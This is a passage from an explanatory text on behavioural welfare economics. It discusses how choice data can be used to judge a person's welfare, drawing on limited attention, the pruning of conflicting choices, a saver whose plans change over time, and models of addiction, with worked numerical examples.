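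Their main example uses a theory of limited attention. The person has a ranking but applies it only to the options she considers. The theory's one restriction on her attention is that removing an option she has overlooked doesn't change which options she considers. The analyst sees six choices.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, e} | e |
| {e, f} | f |
| {a, b, d} | d |
| {a, d, e} | a |
| {b, d, e} | b |
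| {b, e, f} | e |

These choices look compatible with the theory. Suppose the person ranks the options a, d, e, b, f from best to worst, and on each menu considers only the option she takes and any that rank below it. She then always takes the best option she considers, and nothing in the six menus violates the restriction on attention.

The contradiction takes four steps to reach and appears when the analyst asks what the chooser would take from {b, d}, a choice that was never observed.

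1. She takes a from {a, d, e} but e from {a, e}. Removing d changed her choice, so she must have been considering d. She took a anyway, so she ranks a above d.
2. She takes e from {b, e, f} but f from {e, f}. By the same reasoning she was considering b, and she ranks e above b.
3. She takes d from {a, b, d}. Since she ranks a above d, she must have overlooked a. Removing a therefore leaves her considering the same options, and she would take d from {b, d}.
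4. She takes b from {b, d, e}. Since she ranks e above b, she must have overlooked e. Removing e changes nothing, and she would take b from {b, d}.

She can't do both, so the theory is false for her, although it accounts for all her observed choices. An analyst who checked only the six menus might have used the ranking a, d, e, b, f as a guide to her welfare. According to de Clippel and Rozen, earlier tests of limited attention and similar theories could lead to this mistake because they checked only the observed menus.

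She chooses d from {a, b, d} and b from {b, d, e}, which violates the weak axiom, and the missing menu, {b, d}, is the overlap of those two menus. De Clippel and Rozen show that limited attention is much easier to test when the record includes the overlap of every two menus that conflict in this way. For a theory in which people first draw up a shortlist and then choose from it, the helpful menus are all those with two options, plus any with three options whose pairwise choices form a cycle, such as the {a, b, c} missing from Bernheim and Rangel's example. Without such menus, testing either theory is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method works for every record unless P = NP.

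Even when a theory of this kind is right, a sparse record of choices may only partly answer the welfare question. Suppose someone with limited attention chooses a from {a, b, d, e} but b from {a, b}. Removing d and e changed her choice, so she was considering at least one of them, and a is better for her than whichever she considered. We can't tell from these two choices which one that was, or whether a is better for her than b.

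Observing her choice from {a, b, d} would also help. If she takes a from that menu, then removing d changes her choice, so a is better than d. If she takes anything else, then removing e from the original four changes her choice, so a is better than e. The analyst can't choose which comparison to learn, but is certain to learn one of them.

### Ranges instead of rankings

When choice data fit several accounts of what a person values, an analyst can report how much the welfare estimate varies across those accounts. Kocourek, Steiner and Stewart (2024), in *Boundedly rational demand*, do this for consumer surplus, which is the value of a good to its buyer minus the price. Their analyst knows how often people buy at each price and how often each price occurs, but not whether buyers attend to the price.

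They assume that no shopper would do better on average by always buying the good or by never buying it, rather than assuming that everyone chooses perfectly. The good's value to a shopper must therefore be at least the average price at which she buys, or she would do better never to buy. It must also be no more than the average price at which she declines, or she would do better always to buy.

Suppose prices are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and a share 1 − p of shoppers buys at price p. This pattern could arise if each shopper buys whenever the price is below a personal threshold t, with thresholds also spread evenly between $0 and $1. In the standard analysis, t is what the good is worth to the shopper. Her surplus then averages t²/2, and the average over all shoppers is 1/6, or about 17 cents.

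But a shopper might look at the price only when she notices a sale sign. She then buys only at sale prices, even if the good is worth more to her than that. Under the weaker assumption, its value to a shopper with threshold t can be anything from t/2, the average price she pays, to (1 + t)/2, the average price she turns down. At the lower value her surplus is zero. At the higher value it is

t × [(1 + t)/2 − t/2] = t/2,

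which averages 1/4 over all shoppers. The data are therefore compatible with any surplus from nothing to 25 cents. Kocourek and colleagues prove that no other account satisfying their assumption gives a figure outside this range. The standard estimate is inside it but isn't the maximum, because an analyst who assumes perfect attention can underestimate how much inattentive buyers value the good.

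Data from a second market can narrow the range. Suppose the same shoppers also face prices spread evenly between 33 cents and $1, and there they all buy up to 67 cents and never above it. The average price they pay is 50 cents, so the good must be worth at least that to each of them. In the first market they buy half the time and spend an average of 1/6. Their surplus there must be at least

½ × ½ − 1/6 = 1/12,

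or about 8 cents instead of zero. The second market also excludes the standard account of the first one, in which some shoppers value the good at almost nothing.

More data narrow this range because Kocourek and colleagues assume that the good is worth the same to each shopper in both markets. P* makes no such assumption, so a second market could only add conflicts. Their method also needs the whole demand curve and requires that shoppers' values be unrelated to the price they face. The limits it gives when combining several markets are valid but sometimes wider than necessary.

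Analysts who want to know whether a price change hurt someone often see only part of what that person buys. In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) describe a shopper who visits a grocery store twice. On the first visit, fresh produce and pizza each cost $1, and she buys three units of produce and one of pizza. On the second, produce costs $2 and pizza still costs $1, and she buys one unit of produce and four of pizza. On each visit, the other visit's basket would have cost more than she spent, so her purchases don't reveal which basket she prefers. Other things being equal, she is still better off at the first visit's prices, because produce is cheaper and pizza costs the same.

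Deb and colleagues extend this idea to cases where some prices rise and others fall. If the basket the consumer bought at one set of prices would have cost less at another, the other prices are better for her, because she could have bought the same basket and had money left for things the analyst doesn't observe.

This sensible rule can contradict itself, even for a shopper whose purchases satisfy GARP. Suppose that on her first visit two goods cost $2 and $1, and she buys four units of the first good. On her second visit they cost $1 and $2, and she buys one unit of the second good.

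| Basket | Cost at first prices | Cost at second prices |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on first visit | $8 | $4 |
| Bought on second visit | $1 | $2 |

The basket the shopper bought on the first visit is cheaper at the second visit's prices, which implies that the second prices are better for her, but the basket from the second visit is cheaper at the first visit's prices, which implies the opposite. Her purchases therefore don't settle which prices are better for her, even though they are consistent. They satisfy GARP because she spent only $2 on the second visit, when the first basket would have cost $4.

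Part of the explanation may be missing from the record. She spent four times as much on the first visit, and the analyst doesn't know why. GARP can hold however much her wealth changes between visits, because it tests only whether she spent a given amount sensibly on these goods. Comparing prices requires her circumstances to be more stable. Deb and colleagues add a condition that forbids loops in the ranking of prices, and show that it holds exactly when the shopper behaves as if trading off the goods she buys against the money she spends. A large inheritance or a change in rent could disturb that trade-off.

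They tested the theory on household spending surveys from Canada and the United Kingdom. Each survey round covered different households, so the researchers couldn't follow any household through a price change. They assumed that the mix of preferences in the population stayed the same, and calculated the smallest and largest shares of households that each price change could have made better or worse off. The data supported the theory, and the gap between the two shares was almost always less than ten percentage points.

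## When may some choices be set aside as poor evidence of welfare?

The verdict on Norma's lunch can go either way, depending on whether the analyst discards her evening orders or her noon orders. Analysts could therefore reach the verdict they want by pruning the choices that contradict it. Bernheim and Rangel allow pruning, but they want analysts to state their grounds openly and to use objective criteria where possible.

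### When the chooser misreads the menu

American visitors to the UK are often hurt or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. An analyst who took every choice at face value would conclude that these visitors prefer stepping in front of a car to waiting. Bernheim and Rangel think the visitors were probably not paying attention, and would look instead at what the same people do after noticing the traffic.

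Bernheim and Rangel's criterion excludes a choice situation if the person choosing misperceived the menu. The person may have paid attention to only a few of the options, forgotten a relevant fact or forecast the consequences badly. An analyst who knew which menu the person had in mind could keep the choice and treat it as a choice from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that economists, neuroscientists and psychologists usually can't identify that menu.

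Suppose someone picks x after hearing a description of two options, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. The two choices alone don't show which is the better guide to the person's welfare. But if the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that the person is blind, or a brain scan shows damage to the circuits that process vision, x is clearly the better guide. These facts are evidence about whether the person took in the information, not about what the person wants.

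Less dramatic evidence can also be enough, such as a person's admission that she misunderstood the offer, or a short quiz that shows she did. If there is no hard evidence but most people would agree that a situation is likely to cause confusion, Bernheim and Rangel would label it provisionally suspect. Anyone who disagrees can include the situation in the analysis again and see whether the welfare conclusion changes.

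They define a mistake as a choice that is both made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in non-suspect situations. A visitor who looks right, sees the car and still steps out has made no mistake in this sense, however foolish the choice looks. The definition also avoids the circularity that Bernheim finds in common accounts, where economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with "true preferences" and then infer true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes.

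Bernheim's distinction between direct and indirect judgements limits the criterion. Direct judgements are about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, and indirect judgements are about the means to those outcomes. When Norma picks the yellow box because she misremembers what is in it, her indirect judgement is poor, but there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. If she knows what apples and pears are like and picks pears, an analyst who thinks apples would do more for her is only disagreeing with her. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has produced evidence against indirect judgements but none against direct ones.

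Bernheim argues that research has found problems with people's reasoning only in limited areas. This is his response to the possible objection that nearly all the choices we observe are about means, and that people reason too badly for any of them to count. For some people, though, nearly every choice is suspect. Bernheim and Rangel mention dementia and early childhood, and suggest using the choices of similar people who can decide competently. But a calm person's choices would be a poor substitute for those of someone who has paralysing anxiety attacks, because the calm person doesn't feel the dread. The analyst would need to predict what a clear-headed person would choose if they felt it too.

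### Letting the person decide which choices count

Norma was neither drunk nor confused when she placed her noon orders, so an analyst can't discard them on the grounds that she misread the menu. The analyst might ask her whether the order from the evening before or the one at noon should count. Her answer would be a meta-choice, which is a choice between choice situations.

Bernheim and Rangel point out that a meta-choice of this kind can't take place later than the earlier of the two choices, so Norma must answer before lunch, at a distance from the food. This is a problem because the analyst wanted to find out whether people choose better at a distance.

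A meta-choice is one more choice situation, so adding it to the welfare-relevant domain can remove comparisons from P* but can't create any. To gain a comparison, the analyst must also discard the situation that Norma voted against, which assumes that her meta-choice has more authority than the choice it overrules. The analyst could ask Norma whether it does, but her answer would be a higher-level meta-choice that needs its own justification. There is no natural place to stop, and her answer at each level could reverse her answer at the level below.

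Meta-choices can contain the same errors as ordinary choices. Kőszegi and Rabin return to their gambler, who believes that tails is due after three heads in a row, and have the gambler choose between two menus of bets.

| Coin | Bet 1 | Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, which has just come up heads three times | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
| B, which nobody has flipped yet | $120 on heads, $89 on tails | $84 on heads, $120 on tails |

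With coin A, the gambler would take bet 2, which is worth $102.50 on average if the coin is fair. With coin B, the gambler would take bet 1, worth $104.50, so the menu for coin B is better for the gambler. But the gambler may well choose coin A, because its bets pay slightly more and three heads seem to make it predictable.

### Coherence, and a saver who changes her mind

Another possible ground for pruning is coherence. If most of a person's choices fit together and a few don't, the analyst could ignore the few as anomalies. But any single choice is coherent by itself. Norma's four evening orders fit a ranking and so do her four noon orders, so coherence gives no reason to prefer either set. Bernheim and Rangel admit they have no general way to tell when a coherent set is too narrow, but they think the idea applies naturally to saving.

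They use the model of impatience from the earlier discussion of P*, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In it, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β further reduces the weight on every period after the current one. When a person compares two future periods, β applies equally to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Once the earlier period arrives, β no longer applies to it, and she wants to shift consumption towards it.

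Suppose a woman has $60,000 to spend over three years. She earns no interest, her utility from spending c in a year is √c, β = ½ and δ = 1. In year 1, she most prefers to spend $40,000 that year and $10,000 in each of the next two. But in year 2, with $20,000 left, she would rather spend $16,000 that year and leave $4,000 for year 3.

Bernheim and Rangel distinguish between a one-shot precommitment, in which a person fixes all her remaining spending at a single date, and a staged choice, in which she decides a bit at a time. Many economists think a one-shot choice reflects a single point of view while a staged choice mixes several, so Bernheim and Rangel consider what happens if the analyst keeps only the one-shot choices.

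This doesn't remove the conflict, because her year 1 commitment to split the last $20,000 evenly and her year 2 commitment to $16,000 and $4,000 are both one-shot choices. Even so, under P*, the plan she favours in year 1 is the only optimal way to spend the $60,000.

The reason is that nobody can choose past consumption. Compare three plans.

| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
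| A | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $40,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 |
| C | $39,990 | $10,005 | $10,005 |

P* doesn't rank A against B, because she chooses A in year 1 and B in year 2. Plan C is almost identical to A, and in year 1 she would choose it over B. In year 2 she can no longer choose between B and C, because they differ in year-1 spending, which has already happened. Every observable one-shot choice between them therefore favours C, so P* ranks C above B and B isn't optimal.

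Any other rival to A fails in the same way. If she prefers some plan to the rival in year 1, then after a small change to first-year spending, her later choices can no longer compare the two. Plan A can't fail, because in year 1 she would choose it over everything else she can afford.

Economists who treat each year's decision-maker as a separate self usually avoid this result by assuming that later selves don't care about the past. That assumption oddly implies that saving everything for the final year is always efficient, even for someone with no tendency to change her mind, because any other plan takes something from the last self. The assumption is also untestable because, as Bernheim shows, one can add any function of past consumption to a later self's utility without changing her choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore ask which plans would be efficient however the later selves felt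 about the past, and prove that these are exactly the plans that are optimal when only one-shot choices count.

The analysis favors the saver's first-year view because her later views go unrecorded. At 65, she may wish she had spent less at 30, but she can't make a choice that would reveal that wish. The result also depends on when the analysis begins. If it begins in year 2, with the $40,000 already spent, every split of the remaining $20,000 from $10,000/$10,000 to $16,000/$4,000 is optimal.

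The first year's view is not especially patient either, because it gives year 1 four times as much as each later year. Bernheim and Rangel note that the result is close to the "long-run criterion", which discounts by δ alone, only if the first period is short. If each period were a day, she would splurge on the first day and spread the rest evenly over the other days.

Bernheim and Rangel consider two more criteria and find problems with both. The first is to keep only simple choices between two options. In the saving model this gives the same answer as one-shot commitments, but in general P* can cycle when the data contain only pairs. The second is to go by what the person chooses most often. But there is no neutral way to count, since an analyst can create as many ancillary conditions as they like by varying some detail. Counting dates favours patience in the saver's case, because at every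 date before year 2 she would treat years 2 and 3 equally. Counting the situations people ordinarily face may favour impatience. A person may also choose best in a rare situation, for example if she understands her options only when they are presented in an unusual way.

### The same choices under different theories

Some economists would rather explain how choices go wrong than discard them. If a theory describes how a person's preferences turn into choices, the analyst can infer the preferences from the choices. Bernheim objects that different theories can predict identical choices but imply different conclusions about welfare, and he uses the β, δ model to show this.

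One theory is that the saver really cares about all three years equally, but an irrational attraction to the present makes her overvalue the current year. Another is that she really discounts by β again for each further year, but an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her give it too much weight. Both theories predict every choice she makes, but they differ on how she should spend the $60,000.

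| Reading of her choices | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull of the present is the error | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Worry about the distant future is the error | $45,700 | $11,400 | $2,900 |
| No error, but only one-shot choices count | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Bernheim gives several more readings, including one in which a patient planner and a short-sighted doer bargain inside the person choosing, with β as the planner's bargaining weight. Brain scans don't settle the matter, because much of the disagreement is about what to call a preference. Researchers have found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions, but activity in one region might be the bias that distorts that person's choices or part of the preference that ought to guide them.

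This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a theory to infer welfare from choices. How serious it is depends on how much independent support the theory has.

### Working backwards from a theory of mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin infer from the gambler's money bets a belief that tails is due after three heads, then use that belief to interpret choices where preferences are less obvious. Suppose that after three heads the gambler prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Before any flips, the gambler prefers the option with more fruit. Because the gambler expects tails after three heads, the later choice is mainly one of 4 oranges over 5 apples. Bernheim and Rangel's approach would discard this choice because it rests on a false belief, but Kőszegi and Rabin use it to infer that the gambler likes oranges more than apples.

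A gambler who bets on tails after heads could be committing the gambler's fallacy, or could simply enjoy making that bet. The case for calling it a mistake is that the fallacy predicts the behaviour in advance, while the enjoyment explanation has to be invented after the fact. It is harder to identify a mistake when someone may be better off without access to sweets but never chooses to restrict herself. She may wrongly expect to resist them, or she may know she won't but find restricting herself unpleasant. In simple settings, her choices are the same under both explanations.

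Rubinstein and Salant write the theory of mistakes down explicitly, as a rule that lists every ranking a person might report given her true one. They call this rule a distortion function. Suppose someone ranks a left-wing party (L), a centre party (C) and a right-wing party (R) on two occasions:

- Occasion 1: L, then C, then R.
- Occasion 2: C, then R, then L.

P* ranks only C above R, the one comparison on which both reports agree. Now suppose the person makes only small errors, which can reverse two parties only if they are next to each other in her true ranking. With three parties, this means that her true favourite never falls below her true least favourite. The analyst can then work out the true ranking:

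1. Her true favourite must be above her true least favourite in both reports.
2. The reports disagree about L and C, and about L and R. They agree only that C is above R.
3. So C must be her true favourite and R her least favourite, which leaves L in the middle.

Her true ranking is C, L, R. On the first occasion she reversed C and L, and on the second she reversed L and R. Combined with one assumption, her two conflicting reports give a complete ranking, whereas P* gives only a single comparison.

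If she ever reported R above C, her reports would conflict on every pair, and no true ranking would fit them. Rubinstein and Salant would then reject the small-errors theory. When more than one theory fits the reports, they keep every ranking that is compatible with at least one of those theories.

Bernheim doesn't think surviving such a test is enough. Supporters of every theory that fits can make the same claim, and the β, δ model shows that some rival theories will fit any choices the person makes. In the party example, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that her errors are small, and the two reports provide no evidence for it. A survey researcher might find such evidence, for instance, by checking whether people who answer the same question twice tend to swap only neighbouring options.

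### Consequences the chooser leaves out

*Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) describes a chooser who understands the options but overlooks how an action will change his own state of mind. In the paper's example, a man is deciding whether to drink. Drinking is worth 1 to him and being drunk is worth −2.

| | If he is drunk | If he is sober |
|---|---|---|
| He drinks | −1 | 1 |
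| He doesn't drink | −2 | 0 |

A man who takes his state as given will drink, because drinking adds 1 whether he imagines himself drunk or sober. But drinking makes him drunk, so his only possible outcomes are −1 if he drinks and 0 if he doesn't, and he would have done better not to drink.

His choices give no sign of this because they are perfectly consistent. He drinks every time, so P* ranks drinking above not drinking. Bernheim and Rangel's definition counts his choice as a mistake only if there is evidence that he ignored the effect of drinking and he chose not to drink on an occasion when he took that effect into account.

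With larger menus, people's choices can show signs that they choose in this way. Dalton and Ghosal prove that if such a person takes an option from a large menu, he is still willing to take it from any smaller menu that contains it, but his choices may break the stricter condition that a single ranking requires. They think that choices with this pattern, together with a further consistency condition, suggest a strong possibility that the person isn't acting in his own interest. Commenting on their earlier work, Bernheim calls this an interpretation rather than a well-supported inference. Dalton and Ghosal claim to identify harmful choices from choice data alone only in special circumstances, where the analyst can observe the person in two different scenarios.

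Dalton and Ghosal also disagree with Bernheim and Rangel about what belongs in the description of an option. Dalton and Ghosal hold that being drunk is part of what happens to a man who drinks and matters to his welfare. An analyst who classed it as an ancillary condition would leave out what makes drinking bad for him.

### Learning from people the frame doesn't move

The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck learn from people whose decisions don't conflict, so they don't have to choose between conflicting decisions. For example, suppose one group of employees has to opt in to a workplace savings plan, and 40 per cent join. The employer enrols a similar group automatically, and 90 per cent stay in.

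We observe each employee under only one default. But if making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it, 40 per cent of employees would be in the plan under either default, 10 per cent would be out under either, and the remaining 50 per cent would follow the default. Among those whose choice doesn't depend on the default, four in five choose the plan.

If consistent employees choose what is good for them, the plan is better for at least 40 per cent of employees and worse for at least 10 per cent. The data don't show whether it is better or worse for the other half. An analyst could assume that they resemble the consistent employees, perhaps after adjusting for age and income. But people who follow defaults may differ in ways that matter for saving, such as having less money or less time to think about it. The method also fails if consistent employees are consistently wrong, like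 the drinker.

### Is there an error to correct?

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Robert Sugden rejects the idea behind most of these proposals, that each person has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences who has to act through an error-prone psychological shell. To call a choice an error, an economist must assume some process of reasoning that would have led the person to the correct one. Sugden says that behavioural economists haven't described this process and that psychology gives no reason to think it exists.

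We can observe that people choose differently in different contexts, and psychologists can explain why without labeling one choice correct and another biased. Sugden suspects that context affects people's thoughts about what matters in life just as it affects their choice of lunch. If so, there may be no fact about whether Norma "really" prefers the salad.

Bernheim replied that the objection misdescribes the approach he developed with Rangel. That approach treats only errors of fact or logic as mistakes, and it accepts direct judgements even when they depend on context. In *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021), Thoma also argues that their framework withstands the criticism. She suggests that latent preferences need not already exist in someone's head, and could be those the person would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from their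 current interests. Sugden answers that those interests may also change with context.

Despite their disagreement, Bernheim and Sugden both doubt that people have a complete set of true preferences, and both accept that correctly informed choices may conflict. Bernheim's standard also rules out some familiar reasons for setting choices aside. The saver's impatience isn't an error of fact, and Bernheim thinks that complaints about weakness of will usually express a disagreement about what she should want. Incoherence doesn't show that she misunderstood anything either, so by this standard it isn't enough to justify discarding her staged choices.

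A consumer makes a factual error if she wrongly predicts how she will spend in later years. Bernheim suggests a thought experiment to detect this error. A machine will make her later spending decisions exactly as she would have made them. She receives a full description of how it will choose, then decides how much to spend this year. If she spends a different amount from what she chose when she expected to make the later decisions herself, she had misjudged her own future behaviour.

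The remaining dispute is about how to recognise a factual error. Sugden accepts setting aside Norma's choice between fruit boxes, because she mistakenly believes that a box of pears contains bananas. But he objects to a financial literacy experiment in which Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi asked people to value investments described in two equivalent ways. For example, one description might say that $100 will grow at 7 per cent a year for ten years, and the other that the investment will pay $197 after ten years. Someone who forgets that interest earns interest would expect only $170 from the first description, and might value the investment less as a result. When people failed to understand compound interest, the researchers treated their valuation of the stated payout as the correct one.

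Sugden compares the two descriptions to two equally correct languages. Investment firms use both. Someone untrained in finance probably doesn't work out the final payout and then decide what it is worth to her today. She may respond directly to "7 per cent a year" without forming any belief about the payout that the analyst could correct. Her failure to understand compound interest means she lacks a method used in theories of rational choice, but it doesn't show that her valuation was a mistake.

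Bernheim would accept comprehension tests as evidence, along with direct findings about memory, attention and learning. Sugden wants evidence of how the person actually reasons, showing that she forms a belief about the payout and values the investment based on that belief.

Bernheim has also suggested a test with money at stake. People who know only the interest rate could pay to learn the final payout, and people who know the payout could pay to learn the interest rate. If people pay to learn the payout but not the rate, the two descriptions aren't interchangeable to them, which would weaken Sugden's comparison with languages. This result still wouldn't show that they had the wrong payout in mind when they gave their original valuation.

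## What do an addicted person's choices show about that person's welfare?

In 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent gave up for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), who cite these figures in *From neuroscience to public policy*, also note that some addicts check into locked clinics and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes them ill if they drink. An analyst who judges welfare by choice has to decide what to conclude about people who spend money both on a drug and on avoiding it.

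### One smoker, three choices

Suppose a woman has smoked for years, usually with her coffee after dinner. Coffee is now a cue, something in her surroundings that she associates with smoking and that sets off a craving.

| When she chooses | Her options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| In the evening, with coffee | Smoke or abstain | Smoke |
| In the evening, without coffee | Smoke or abstain | Abstain |
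| The day before | Keep her cigarettes, or pay $3 to have none in the house | Pay $3 |

The last choice is a precommitment, which is a choice between menus, so the analyst has to work out what the smoker thought she was giving up. If she knew that there would be coffee and that she would smoke, then by paying she chose abstaining over smoking. On that reading, how P* ranks smoking and abstaining depends on which choices the analyst observes.

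| Choices in the data | Verdict of P* |
|---|---|
| With coffee only | Smoking is better |
| Precommitment only | Abstaining is better |
| All three | Neither ranks above the other |

A tobacco company's sales records would support the first verdict and a clinic's records the second.

The analyst could try to remove the conflict by redescribing the options. Norma's hunger when she eats is part of her lunch, and the smoker's craving is likewise part of her evening without cigarettes. Abstaining with coffee and abstaining without it are then different options, so the smoker's two evening choices no longer conflict. But the day before, she paid to avoid smoking on an evening when she expected coffee, and that still conflicts with her choice to smoke when the coffee arrives. Economists have three main accounts of this conflict.

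### Smoking as part of a plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts have stable preferences and take the future into account. In their model, a person's past smoking builds up a stock, S. If she smokes at rate c, the stock changes at rate c − wS, where w is the rate at which it wears off. A larger stock harms her health and earnings, but it also makes the next cigarette more appealing.

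The true cost of a cigarette to her is its price in the shop plus the future damage it does. Past smoking raises both the appeal and the cost, and she is potentially addicted if the appeal rises by more, so that smoking more now leads her to smoke more later. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

(r + 2w)k > h,

where r is the rate at which she discounts the future, k is how much past smoking adds to the appeal of another cigarette, and h is how quickly the damage mounts as the stock grows. Impatient people are more at risk because a high r makes future damage count for less.

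When addiction is strong, the model has a tipping point. Someone whose stock is below it drifts towards not smoking, and someone above it smokes more and more. A period of stress, such as a war or a divorce, can push a person over the tipping point and leave her addicted after the stress ends. The model also explains why people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly, accepting a large short-term loss for a larger gain later.

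Becker and Murphy's best evidence is that smokers respond to news about the future. They cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent after 11 years. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found earlier tests of the theory fragile. However, their own test used tax rises that US states had enacted but not yet applied, and it showed that smoking fell once a rise was announced. But *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

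If the theory is right, the smoker's evening cigarette is good evidence of what is best for her given her past, and governments should regulate smoking only to the extent that it harms other people. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are miserable, but they think that misery often causes addiction and that these people would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from using the drug. They compare smokers who want to quit but can't with single people who want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently larger than the short-term losses.

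The $3 payment is harder to explain. A person who makes a consistent plan and follows it never gains by losing an option, since she could choose not to take it. Becker and Murphy expect addicts to try clinics, chewing gum or jogging to make stopping less painful, so a defender of their model could say that the smoker is paying for an evening with fewer cravings. That explanation works if having no cigarettes in the house weakens her cravings, but not if she is paying only to stop herself from smoking.

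### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from choices like the $3 payment. In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant to keep hamburgers off the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer infer her temptation from this preference for a smaller menu. They value a menu A at

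U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The function u ranks the options as she would if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. When she chooses from the menu, she takes the option with the highest u + v. She also bears a cost of self-control, equal to the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one she takes.

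Suppose that for the smoker, abstaining has u = 10 and v = 0. Smoking has u = 4, with v = 3 on an evening without coffee and v = 8 on one with coffee. Letting v vary with the cue extends Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, which has a single v. Her welfare is then as follows.

| | Without coffee | With coffee |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes in the house | 10 | 10 |
| Cigarettes in the house, and she abstains | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
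| Cigarettes in the house, and she smokes | 4 | 4 |

When there are cigarettes in the house, she abstains on evenings without coffee, because 7 is more than 4, and smokes on evenings with coffee, because 4 is more than 2. On either kind of evening, she would be better off with no cigarettes in the house. All three of her choices are therefore correct, and the analyst doesn't need to discard any of them. They don't conflict, because abstaining with cigarettes within reach is a different experience from abstaining when there are none.

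Getting rid of her cigarettes therefore makes her better off, but shaming her into resisting them over coffee makes her worse off than if she had smoked. Getting rid of them also helps on evenings when she would have abstained anyway. Her evening choices could never reveal that benefit, because she abstains either way.

An analyst can estimate u from how she ranks one-option menus, and v from how much a temptation lowers the value of a menu. Without coffee, adding cigarettes to a menu lowers its value from 10 to 7, so their pull is 3. With coffee she gives in, so the analyst can learn only that the pull is at least 6.

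The formula follows from three standard axioms and a fourth, Set Betweenness. Set Betweenness requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. This excludes temptations that build up as more of them appear, and some cases where she can't predict what will tempt her. In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) relax the model so that strong temptations weaken self-control. Her choices may then violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

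Two other features matter more for welfare. In the formula, removing the tempting option eliminates the cost of temptation. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that addicts often enter locked clinics expecting to have cravings there, because they want to control how they respond to them. Gul and Pesendorfer also treat the day-before ranking as the standard for her welfare, though choices alone don't require this. They show that someone who always gives in to temptation behaves exactly like someone whose preferences change between morning and noon. If her preferences do change, removing the hamburger helps the morning self and hurts the noon self, so it isn't a clear improvement.

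### Cues that trigger mistakes

The third account treats some drug use as a malfunction. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) build a model on three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience with a drug makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts know they are susceptible and try to manage it.

At any moment, a person in the model is in one of two modes. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including how today's choices affect her chances of losing control later. In the hot mode, she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. The hot mode is temporary, but it becomes more likely the more she has used the drug and the more cues she encounters.

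In the cold mode, the smoker therefore has to decide how much risk to take. Suppose an evening at a café is worth 4 to her, but smoking a cigarette in the hot mode would lower her welfare by 6. If the café has a 50 per cent chance of triggering the hot mode, the expected loss is 3 and she should go. At 80 per cent the expected loss is 4.8, and she should stay at home or leave her cigarettes with a neighbour.

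Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on research into dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another. In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, animals, often monkeys, saw a cue and received a reward a few seconds later. At first their dopamine system responded to the reward. After repeated trials it responded to the cue instead, and more strongly when the coming reward was larger. If the experimenters then increased the reward, the system responded twice, first to the cue and then to the unexpected extra. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the system forecasts pleasure and corrects its forecasts when they are wrong.

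Other experiments suggest that this forecast is separate from pleasure. Researchers used rats' facial expressions to judge how much the rats liked a taste, and found that stimulating or suppressing the dopamine system made no difference. Injecting amphetamine into part of the system made rats want a reward more without liking it more. People who used amphetamine or nicotine reported the same amount of pleasure whether or not they were given drugs that block dopamine.

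With ordinary goods, a disappointing experience lowers a person's next forecast of enjoyment. Addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the forecast keeps rising however little the person enjoys the drug. Cues later trigger a greatly exaggerated forecast, which people can sometimes override by thinking about the consequences but can't correct.

If this happens over coffee, the smoker's evening choice rests on a false forecast, and Bernheim and Rangel's test for misperceived menus would exclude it. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) offered a somewhat different explanation, in which cues fix a person's attention on the drug and its high. That would also justify excluding the choice.

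This evidence makes it plausible that people can want a drug far more than they will enjoy it. But much of it comes from animals, and it doesn't show which of a particular person's cigarettes were mistakes. In the model, a cue such as coffee only raises the chance of the hot mode, and a person in the cold mode may smoke because she prefers to. An analyst who ignored every choice to smoke over coffee would therefore lose some good evidence of what she prefers.

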